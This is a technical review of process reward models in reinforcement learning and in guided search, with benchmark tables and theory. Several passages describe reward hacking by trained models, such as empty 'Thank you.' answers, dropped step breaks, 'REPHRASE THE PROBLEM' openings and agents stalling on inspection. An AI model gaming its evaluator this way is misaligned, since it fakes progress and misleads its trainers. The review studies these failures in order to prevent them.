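Cheng and colleagues observed three ways in which models exploited the process scores. The first is thinking without solving, which summing the scores encourages. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use, but never substituted a number.

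The second problem is that a badly chosen baseline led the model to write long solutions as a single step. The training program subtracted the average step score of the other answers from the score of each step in an answer, so an answer with more steps lost more. The evaluator recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the model learned to leave those lines out. Computing the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum length instead of the actual length removed this incentive.

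In the third case, the model doesn't attempt the problem and writes "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The evaluator scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even when it is the entire answer. This is the loophole in using the minimum step score as the reward, and it appeared in every experiment that relied on process scores alone. In the main experiment, the process reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

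Before that point, the minimum worked well. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Base model | Untrained | Process scores only | Answer checks only | Process scores and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

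In the last column, the program could check the final answer for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, which was enough to keep training stable. Training with process scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems as training with answer checks alone, in about 30% of the steps.

The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the gain over the other two methods comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods average 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides the later decline of the runs without answer checks, and a developer without reference answers would have trouble finding that checkpoint.

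Answer checks can fail as well. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

### Progress under another policy

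A year earlier, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had argued that a step's score should measure progress rather than correctness. It defines progress as the change that the step makes in the success rate of a second policy $\mu$, called the prover. This change is the step's advantage under $\mu$. A step that restates the problem scores about zero because it doesn't help the prover.

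The policy being trained, $\pi$, then updates as if each step had earned

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ comes from the correctness of final answers and $\alpha$ is the weight on progress. If the prover were the trained policy itself, this would equal

$$V^\pi(s) + (1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$$

The first term is the same for every possible next step, so it doesn't affect which steps become more likely. The second term is the usual update from final answers, but larger. The prover therefore adds information only if it differs from the trained policy.

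It also shouldn't be too strong or too weak. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one after almost none, so both give advantages near zero. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a small update, the guaranteed improvement grows with

$$\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

averaged over states. The first term measures how well the prover distinguishes the steps that the model actually writes. The second is negative if the prover and the model tend to disagree about which steps are good.

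One way to get a suitable prover is to let the model make $K$ attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. With $K = 4$, success rates of 5% and 10% become 19% and 34%, so the gap between them triples. Gaps between high success rates shrink, as they do with all-or-nothing rollout labels.

The sum of these advantages from step $h$ onwards is the final result minus $V^\mu(s_h)$, because the intermediate values cancel, as they do with potential-based bonuses. An algorithm that credited each step with this sum would therefore learn nothing from the prover, on average, that it couldn't learn from final answers. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own advantage.

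That lets the prover's judgement affect the update, but it gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Suppose one method works half the time for both the prover and the model. A second method always works for the model but only 10% of the time for the prover. The second method is better by 0.5 in $Q^\pi$ and worse by 0.4 in $A^\mu$, so the update favours the first method, which is worse for the model, if $\alpha$ is above 1.25.

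Progress rewards raised the MATH accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 7 percentage points over training on outcome scores alone, and were about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, although the models in training soon outperformed it. When Setlur and colleagues used $Q^\mu$ in place of $A^\mu$, models learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that made no progress but still received a reward equal to the prover's whole success rate. In theory, the substitution is harmless if each update considers every possible next step, but real training samples only a few.

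### Tests and successors

The gains seem to depend on the model already solving some of the problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) reimplemented the method, because no official code was available, and tested it on finding paths through a graph. Progress rewards and the other methods they tried all worked on an easy version of the task, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. All of them failed on a version with ten branches of ten nodes, which the model never solved.

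Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two better provers, based on models that solved the hard version about 65% and 85% of the time. With these provers, 50 to 60% of the steps received a nonzero advantage, but the trained model still never found a path, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, the danger described by the theorem's second term. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data solved the problem with outcome rewards alone, but adding graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not. The experiments cover one task and one model of 1.5 billion parameters, so they limit the claims for progress rewards more than they refute them.

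Later work has changed both approaches. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes Process Reward Learning, which derives the step reward from theory. The reward is the advantage under the policy that is optimal when the objective also rewards randomness or penalizes moving away from a reference model, much like the token scores in DPO. In principle, this settles which policy should define the advantage, but the advantage still has to be estimated.

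*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses a verdict on the whole solution as the only reward, instead of the sum or minimum of the step scores. Its evaluator explains and judges each step in writing before giving the verdict. The evaluator learned from the majority votes of 16 model-written checks per solution, without reference answers. A model trained on its verdicts averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked answers. A model trained with an evaluator that judged the steps without written explanations averaged only 44.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from the explanations.

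### Agents that take many turns

Crediting each step only with its own score does not prevent exploitation, as an October 2026 experiment showed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. A language model scored each turn, and the program compared that score with those of other attempts at the same turn. The program then multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it to the credit from the final outcome.

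| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With process scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With process scores, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on inspecting footage and often used up its budget before delivering anything. The judge may have rated each inspection as sensible, but its scores evidently didn't reflect the outcome reward lost by never finishing. Exact advantages under the agent's current policy would have included that lost reward, and adding them would only have enlarged the normal update.

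Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early benefit and avoided most of the damage. The largest gain was on Fine Cut, the longest type of task. The untrained agent took 87 turns on average there and mixed good and bad turns more than on other tasks. An outcome reward treats all those turns alike. Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would need another way to time the decay, such as watching for the outcome reward to fall.

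Fan, Zheng and colleagues found a much larger benefit from step scores in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (December 2026). They asked a general-purpose model whether each step had made progress and used its probability of "yes" as the score. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They note that their credit amounts to a reward with a discount factor of zero and, unlike a potential, can change the policy that training converges to.

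The choice of baseline strongly affected what the agent learned. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching scored 0.46. When the program compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to browse and to buy less often. A true advantage would compare buying with the other actions available in the same state. Fan and colleagues came closer to this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They also tried a simple rule that rewarded any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. With this rule, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and its success rate at iteration 60 was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% without step scores.

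Summing scores doesn't always cause a quick collapse. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained teams of three agents on data analysis and credited each action with the undiscounted sum of its own and later scores. Success rose from 50.0% to 66.7% and then fell to 58.3%. Each agent had a limit of between two and five turns, which restricted what it could gain from extra steps. Li and colleagues blame the decline on their judge, which gave higher scores to tasks that involved predicting numbers than to classification tasks. But the agents couldn't choose their tasks, and the decline may be chance, since it was only from 16 successes to 14 in 24 attempts.

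Process scores are most useful when all attempts at a task have the same outcome. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's average then cancels the outcome reward, so only the process scores distinguish the attempts. The agent can still learn from these scores, but the update has no check on the evaluator's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore uses the outcome checker to control when step-level supervision applies.

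*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage from such errors on a task where a program can check the reasons for a decision exactly. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against one overly optimistic verifier reduced the true reward in every run, though not always significantly. Training against a second such verifier led to worse exploitation.

### Correctness or progress

The remedies are all meant to keep rewards for good steps from adding up without limit, and most retain a reward for the final result. The main exception is Rahman and colleagues' method, which takes its verdict from the evaluator itself. The approaches also define a bad step differently. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a mistake, and the worst mistake determines the value of the solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* likewise objects to summing step scores because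 high-scoring steps can compensate for wrong ones.

Setlur and colleagues allow later gains to offset earlier losses, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. If an incorrect step lowers the prover's chance of success by 0.3 and the next step corrects it, the two advantages are −0.3 and +0.3, which cancel out. The minimum rule would still give the whole solution the incorrect step's low score.

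Swapping the two remedies therefore requires changing the scores too. Suppose a prover's success rate goes from 0.5 to 0.2, then to 0.9 and finally to 1, as a model makes a mistake, recovers and finds the answer. In another solution, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0 in five equal steps. The lowest advantage is −0.3 in the correct solution and −0.1 in the failed one, so the minimum rule would rank the failed solution higher. Summing the advantages gives +0.5 and −0.5, which ranks the correct solution higher.

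## Step-by-step search guided by process scores

A program can also use process scores without training anything, to steer a language model while it works on a problem. The usual method is beam search over reasoning steps. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version:

1. The language model writes $K$ candidates for the first step.
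2. The evaluator scores each candidate.
3. The program keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which again gives $K$ candidates, and the program goes back to step 2 until all $b$ solutions are complete.

The number $b$ is the beam width. With $b = 1$, the search is greedy. If each partial solution gets only one continuation, the search deletes nothing and becomes best-of-N.

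Search is attractive because it can find correct solutions that the model would rarely write in a single attempt. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct. A greedy search with eight candidates per step and a perfect evaluator finds a correct solution 96% of the time while generating only 80 steps.

### What pruning changes

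Reranking keeps every candidate available until the end, whereas beam search deletes branches after every step and cannot recover them. A single bad selection can therefore make beam search fail to solve a problem, even when a deleted branch would have led to a solution.

Each selection also determines what the evaluator scores next. An evaluator trained on rollouts learned from text that the base policy generated without search. After several rounds of pruning, the remaining prefixes are those with high scores, including some that the evaluator overrated. Keeping the best of eight candidates at each of 20 steps can produce a KL divergence from the base policy of up to 24 nats, because the divergence accumulates across steps. Best-of-256 over complete solutions produces at most 4.5 nats.

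*TSR* (2026) measured this shift for agents that learn the simple game FrozenLake from attempts guided by search. With beam widths up to 5, the search shifted the agent's choices by a KL divergence of only about 0.02 to 0.05 per step. Wider searches shifted the choices further and made the trained agents worse.

### Beam search against plain sampling

An early comparison in 2024 tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on the MATH problems, with an evaluator trained on rollouts. Beam search clearly did better than best-of-N with a budget of a few solutions per problem, but often did worse with a budget of 256. Its accuracy on the easier problems fell as the budget grew. It stayed ahead on fairly hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

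Yu and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models and found a sharper reversal. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows beam search's gain or loss in coverage, in percentage points, relative to sampling the same number of solutions independently, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Evaluator | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
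|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The search did worse than independent sampling at 32 solutions, even though it generated about eight times as many steps. In this experiment the damage was worst on hard problems rather than easy ones. The choice of measure may explain the difference. Coverage counts a correct solution even if no evaluator would have picked it, and on hard problems a large pool of independent samples often contains one. Coverage is the right measure for tasks such as formal proof, where a program can check every answer, but it understates how well search does when an evaluator has to choose.

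To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times, and counted a partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the correct answer. When the outcome value model guided the search, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the search discarded all its valid partial solutions at some step. In the other failures, the model had not written a valid partial solution.

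Yu and colleagues then replaced the strict ranking with a random draw that favours high scores. At their highest setting, the best of the 64 candidates is at most 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst, if scores lie between 0 and 1. This nearly random draw of eight candidates kept a valid one more often than the evaluator's top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and by 11.2 on level 5 problems when the training data had excluded that level. An evaluator can rank individual candidates better than chance and still do worse than a nearly random draw if its top eight are similar and share a mistake. They measured only how often the selection kept a valid candidate, not the accuracy of the final answers.

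*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares tree search with best-of-N, both of which depend on the evaluator. The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its companion process reward model on 23 sets of maths problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
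| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which completes partial solutions and averages the final scores, were not significantly worse than best-of-N, but they generated considerably more text without improving the results. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, did far worse.

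The evaluator's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the evaluator assigns credit badly. But some of the drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect value function predicts the outcome less well when more of the solution remains. Their other evidence is stronger. Giving the greedy search 20 candidates per step instead of 6 did not help, and the model often wrote correct solutions that the evaluator failed to rank first.

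Search can beat sampling when it prunes gently and uses an evaluator trained for the purpose. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions, all finished by a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to guide that same model. The search generated two continuations of each partial solution, selected among them only once every 4,096 tokens, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's scores. With a budget of 256 solutions, it averaged 45.7% on four maths competitions, compared with 43.2% for the weighted vote without search and 39.7% for a plain majority vote. Weighting the vote by the scores therefore added more than the search did. With two process reward models from other groups, search added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote.

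Better evaluators also help when the search stays the same. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a small evaluator to reason in writing before it judges each step. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, accuracy was about 5 points higher with this evaluator than with one that was built on the same model but outputs scores directly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) changes only the evaluator's training method and reports a 4.9% advantage over an outcome value model on two maths benchmarks, at a beam width of 4 with 12 continuations each.

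### How much noise a selection can bear

For a single correct candidate and independent Gaussian noise, Dalal and colleagues derive a largest useful pool of $\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$ candidates, where $\Delta$ is the quality gap and $\sigma$ is the noise. This limit applies to each selection in a beam search. In their experiments, a beam of width $k$ has $k^2$ candidates per step, so the largest useful width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down. If the noise is as large as the gap, $\hat n$ is 2.6 and the width is 1, which means no search. If the noise is 40% of the gap, $\hat n$ is 23.8 and the width is 4.

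Dalal and colleagues compared two evaluators on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's text is under that same model. Low perplexity counted as good. The other was a process reward model trained on rollouts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process scores, width 1 | Process scores, width 4 |
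|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The gain of 8.9 points for Mistral shows how much depends on the evaluator, but it doesn't test the formula closely. Nobody measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, and widths above 4, where the process scores might have started to do harm, took too much computation to try.

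Noise of the assumed kind only weakens selection, so it also can't explain the falling scores in the perplexity columns. With noise equal to the gap and 16 candidates, six times more than the formula allows, the correct candidate is still among the top four about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. If the losses of 5.4 and 3.9 points are real, perplexity must systematically favour wrong steps, perhaps because they are more fluent. The losses may also be due to chance, since the standard errors at width 4 are about 3 points.

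Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the gap between the two best scores in a small trial. When perplexity was the score, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections on biology questions. A small gap is a warning, though it can also mean the two candidates are equally good. Comparing width 2 with width 1 on problems with known answers is a more direct test.

A search makes many selections, and the risks accumulate. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Suppose a greedy search has $m$ viable candidates and $n$ others, and the viable ones are better by $\Gamma$. The search certainly goes wrong if every viable candidate has an error below some level $\lambda$ and at least one of the others has an error above $\Gamma + \lambda$. With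 normally distributed noise, the probability of a wrong choice is therefore at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{m}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ can take whatever value makes the bound largest. For $\Gamma = 2\sigma$ and 16 candidates of which 4 are viable, the bound is 1.8% per step, or 16% over ten steps. If only one is viable, it is 20% per step and 89% over ten steps. The same evaluator is thus much less reliable with a weak model, which writes fewer viable steps.

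A beam of width $w$ drops every viable candidate only if at least $w$ wrong ones outscore them all. For language models, though, "unlikely to succeed" would be a more realistic category than "not viable", because a model can notice a mistake and start again, so almost any prefix has some continuation that ends correctly.

### Choosing a beam whose errors differ

A wider beam offers little protection if all its members contain the same overrated idea. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the whole beam at once. Their maximin rule picks the set $S$ of $b$ candidates that maximizes

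$$\sum_{i\in S} f_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $f_i$ is a candidate's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates, from 1 for identical ones down to almost 0. The constant $B$ limits how large the evaluator's error can be and how quickly it can change between similar candidates. Under that limit, the second term is exactly the largest possible error in the set's total score, so the rule maximizes the total that the set is guaranteed to have.

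Suppose the beam has room for two candidates and $B = 0.3$. Two near copies score 0.90 and 0.89, and an unrelated candidate scores 0.75. The two copies have a guaranteed total of $1.79 - 0.3\times 2 = 1.19$. The first copy and the unrelated candidate have a higher guaranteed total, $1.65 - 0.3\times\sqrt{2} = 1.23$, so the rule keeps that pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two maths benchmarks, with a budget of 64 solutions.

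| Model and benchmark | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

They report average relative improvements of 17 to 35% over ordinary beam search. These averages depend heavily on two competitions with 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% means solving two or three more problems. The gains in the table are smaller but still worthwhile, since the rule adds only about 0.3% to the running time.

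When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, accuracy on 100 problems fell by 12.7% with ordinary beam search and 1.4% with maximin. The rule has no effect on greedy search, which keeps only one candidate, because the penalty is the same for every candidate. It therefore can't prevent the failures in their analysis of greedy search, which come from independent noise. It protects beam search against errors that similar candidates share, as in the selections where Yu and colleagues found that random choice did better.

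### Accurate values that mislead a search

Beam search can fail even when the evaluator makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer is a string of 20 bits and the base policy chooses each bit by tossing a coin. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and otherwise 0.

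The evaluator gives each prefix its exact value under the base policy. A string that starts with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so its value is 1/1,024. A string that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. None of the next nine bits changes these values. By the tenth bit, a beam search of any width up to 512 has dropped every string that starts with 0, and it ends with a reward of 1/512.

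The value is correct for a policy that picks the remaining bits at random, but the search would have chosen the last ten bits much better. An agent that acts greedily on its old policy's Q-values makes the same mistake when it avoids a decision point that it used to handle badly. More training data cannot fix this, because the evaluator's values are already correct for the base policy. A search for the best answer needs the value of the best continuation, but rollouts from the base policy estimate the average value across continuations.

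The average is the right quantity for sampling. Suppose a program draws each next step with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y_h \mid y_{<h})\,V(y_{\le h})$, where $y_{<h}$ is the text so far and $y_{\le h}$ includes the new step. Because $V(y_{<h})$ is the average of the next values, the probability of a complete answer is

$$\prod_{h}\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{<h})\,\frac{V(y_{\le h})}{V(y_{<h})} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,r(y)}{V(\varnothing)}$$

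where $V(\varnothing)$ is the value before the first step. The intermediate values cancel, and each answer appears in proportion to its base probability times its reward. In the example, this sampler gets a reward of 1 a third of the time.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search in which mismatch and noise both occur. The search prunes by the model's own probabilities, which it estimates from samples, and uses a reward model only on finished answers. The paper's guarantee requires the correct path to be more probable per step, by some margin, than every other path of the same length. Without that condition, the mismatch between probability and correctness can make a greedy search lose the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

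Noise in the estimates is a separate problem, and more samples reduce it. When every correct token has a probability of 2%, some models still lose the correct answer at least half the time with 156 samples per step. If the condition on the correct path holds, deleting candidates whose estimated probability is below a threshold lowers the number of samples needed from roughly 50 squared to roughly 50. The failure at 156 samples requires a vocabulary of far more than six million tokens, so it matters less for today's models than the mismatch does.

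### Allowing the search to go back

The sampler that multiplies base probabilities by values works only if the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where a string is valid if it contains no *c*. If the evaluator overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,238 *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the expected 5,000. The strings are all valid, but almost none are typical of the strings it was meant to sample.

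Their remedy, called VGB, treats writing as a random walk that can undo its steps. From a partial answer $y_{\le h}$, the program chooses between these moves:

- It deletes the last step, with weight $\hat V(y_{\le h})$.
- It adds a step $y_{h+1}$, with weight $\pi_0(y_{h+1}\mid y_{\le h})\,\hat V(y_{\le h+1})$.

The program also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires. The chance of deletion depends on how the current text's score compares with the scores of the possible continuations, so a low score does not by itself make deletion less likely. The program tends to go back when every continuation scores lower than the current text.

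Errors in the intermediate scores now cancel. Multiplying both weights by $\pi_0(y_{\le h})$, the probability of the text so far, gives the connection between a partial answer and its extension the same weight in both directions, equal to the extension's base probability times its score. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished answer has only one connection, back to the text without its last step, with weight $\pi_0(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the program uses the true reward to score finished answers, the walk therefore visits them in exactly the right proportions, even when the intermediate scores are wrong.

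Larger errors do make the walk longer. If every intermediate score is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true value, the walk needs on the order of $H^2(1+\epsilon)^4$ moves for an answer of $H$ steps, and its chance of stopping at a finished answer may be only about one in $8(1+\epsilon)H$. Including repeated walks, a 100-step answer could take roughly a million moves, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for writing it straight through. Rohatgi and colleagues mention a change that would save a factor of $H$.

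In tests on strings of balanced brackets, no setting of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. The other tests included small artificial tasks and test cases for a Python function, but not long mathematical solutions, where the amount of computation would matter most. VGB also samples good answers instead of searching for the best one, so a developer who wants a single answer still has to draw several samples and rerank them.

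A weaker guarantee holds when the scores are accurate only on average, provided the average is over the answers the program is trying to sample. Another example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows why accuracy on the base policy's own text is not enough. Only strings that begin with a long run of zeros receive any reward, and those with a secret code in the second half receive far more than the rest. An evaluator with no information about the code still has a tiny average error on the base policy's text, because the base policy almost never writes the opening zeros. No efficient method can find the code with that evaluator, with or without backtracking.

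## Planners that search against learned scores

A language model can list a few possible next steps for an evaluator to score. A robot's actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on each joint, so many robots plan by sampling instead. At each time step, the planner goes through this cycle:

1. It draws a few hundred action sequences, for example by adding random noise to a plan from the base policy.
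2. It predicts where each sequence leads and adds up the evaluator's scores along the way.
3. It averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher totals.
4. It executes the first action of this average, then starts again from the new state.

In Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a standard version of this method, a sequence with total score $\hat J_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the search. With $\lambda = 3$, a sequence that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times its weight. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it gets practically all of the weight, so the planner is doing best-of-N over plans at every step. With an extremely high temperature, the scores have almost no effect on the weights.

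Lowering the temperature always raises the expected score. To see what it does to the expected true return $J$, write $\eta = 1/\lambda$ for the strength of the search and differentiate the weighted average:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\frac{\sum_i J_i\,e^{\eta\hat J_i}}{\sum_i e^{\eta\hat J_i}} = \mathbb{E}[J\hat J] - \mathbb{E}[J]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat J] = \text{Cov}(J,\hat J)$$

The averages on the right use the current weights, so searching harder raises the average true return exactly as long as score and true return are positively correlated among the plans that already carry the weight. If the correlation is zero, more search doesn't change the average true return, and if it is negative, more search lowers it.

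### Robots that plan against learned rewards

In November 2026, Bakshi and Bose reported how searching harder affects the true return of simulated robots. Their planner drew 256 sequences of 20 steps around the plan of a cloned policy, one trained to imitate recorded behaviour. In the main experiments it used the exact simulator, so its predictions of where an action would lead were always correct. As a control, they ran it with a perfect evaluator, which used the true reward.

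Two of the main tasks use walking robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". In the others, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the walkers, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of recorded segments, and their choices agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the cheetah and 64% for the hopper. For the arm, a program that imitates an error-prone labeller compared up to 2,000 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred of the arm's pairs blind, marking 13 to 18% as too close to call and getting 97 to 98% of the rest right. A Bradley–Terry model then learned a score per step from each set of labels.

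The table gives the average true return. Gentle search means $\lambda = 3$, and hard search means $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Perfect evaluator, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
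| Learned evaluator, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned evaluator, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

The worst result came from human labels on the drawer task. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and gentle search opened it in 20 of 20. Hard search failed in all 20 runs, and its return of 216 was 76% below the cloned policy's. The planner had already failed in all 20 runs at $\lambda = 0.1$, and adding the second person's labels, for a total of 500, did not help. On the plate task, hard search lost less return with human labels (1,066) than with synthetic labels on the same 300 pairs (499).

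The perfect evaluator shows that most of this damage comes from the learned scores. The hopper is an exception, since its return fell from 575 to 396 under harder search even with the true reward. The planner ignores everything beyond its 20 steps, and the hopper often fell over later in the episode. A value estimate at the end of each plan, as in lookahead, is meant to account for consequences beyond those steps.

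Hard search also helped in some cases. On the window, it raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. On the drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels made hard search safe, with a return of 948, slightly better than the cloned policy. The same number of labels did not help on the plate, where hard search scored 319.

Within each task, the results fell close to a curve of the form $ad - bd^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from equal weights. Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-N. Results on the cheetah and hopper tasks improved at first and then worsened, while results on the drawer and plate tasks worsened from the start when the evaluator had 500 labels.

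The failures persisted when a learned dynamics model replaced the exact simulator. Search still improved results with the perfect evaluator, but harder search against a learned evaluator lowered the return on the drawer task from 842 to 650. An evaluator that scored camera images ordered 87% of held-out pairs correctly, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

### Accurate on held-out pairs, nearly blind on proposals

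The drawer evaluator with 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly. On the planner's own proposals, its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the true returns. For normally distributed quantities, a correlation of $\rho$ means that two random plans are in the right order with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

which is 52% for $\rho = 0.07$, hardly better than tossing a coin.

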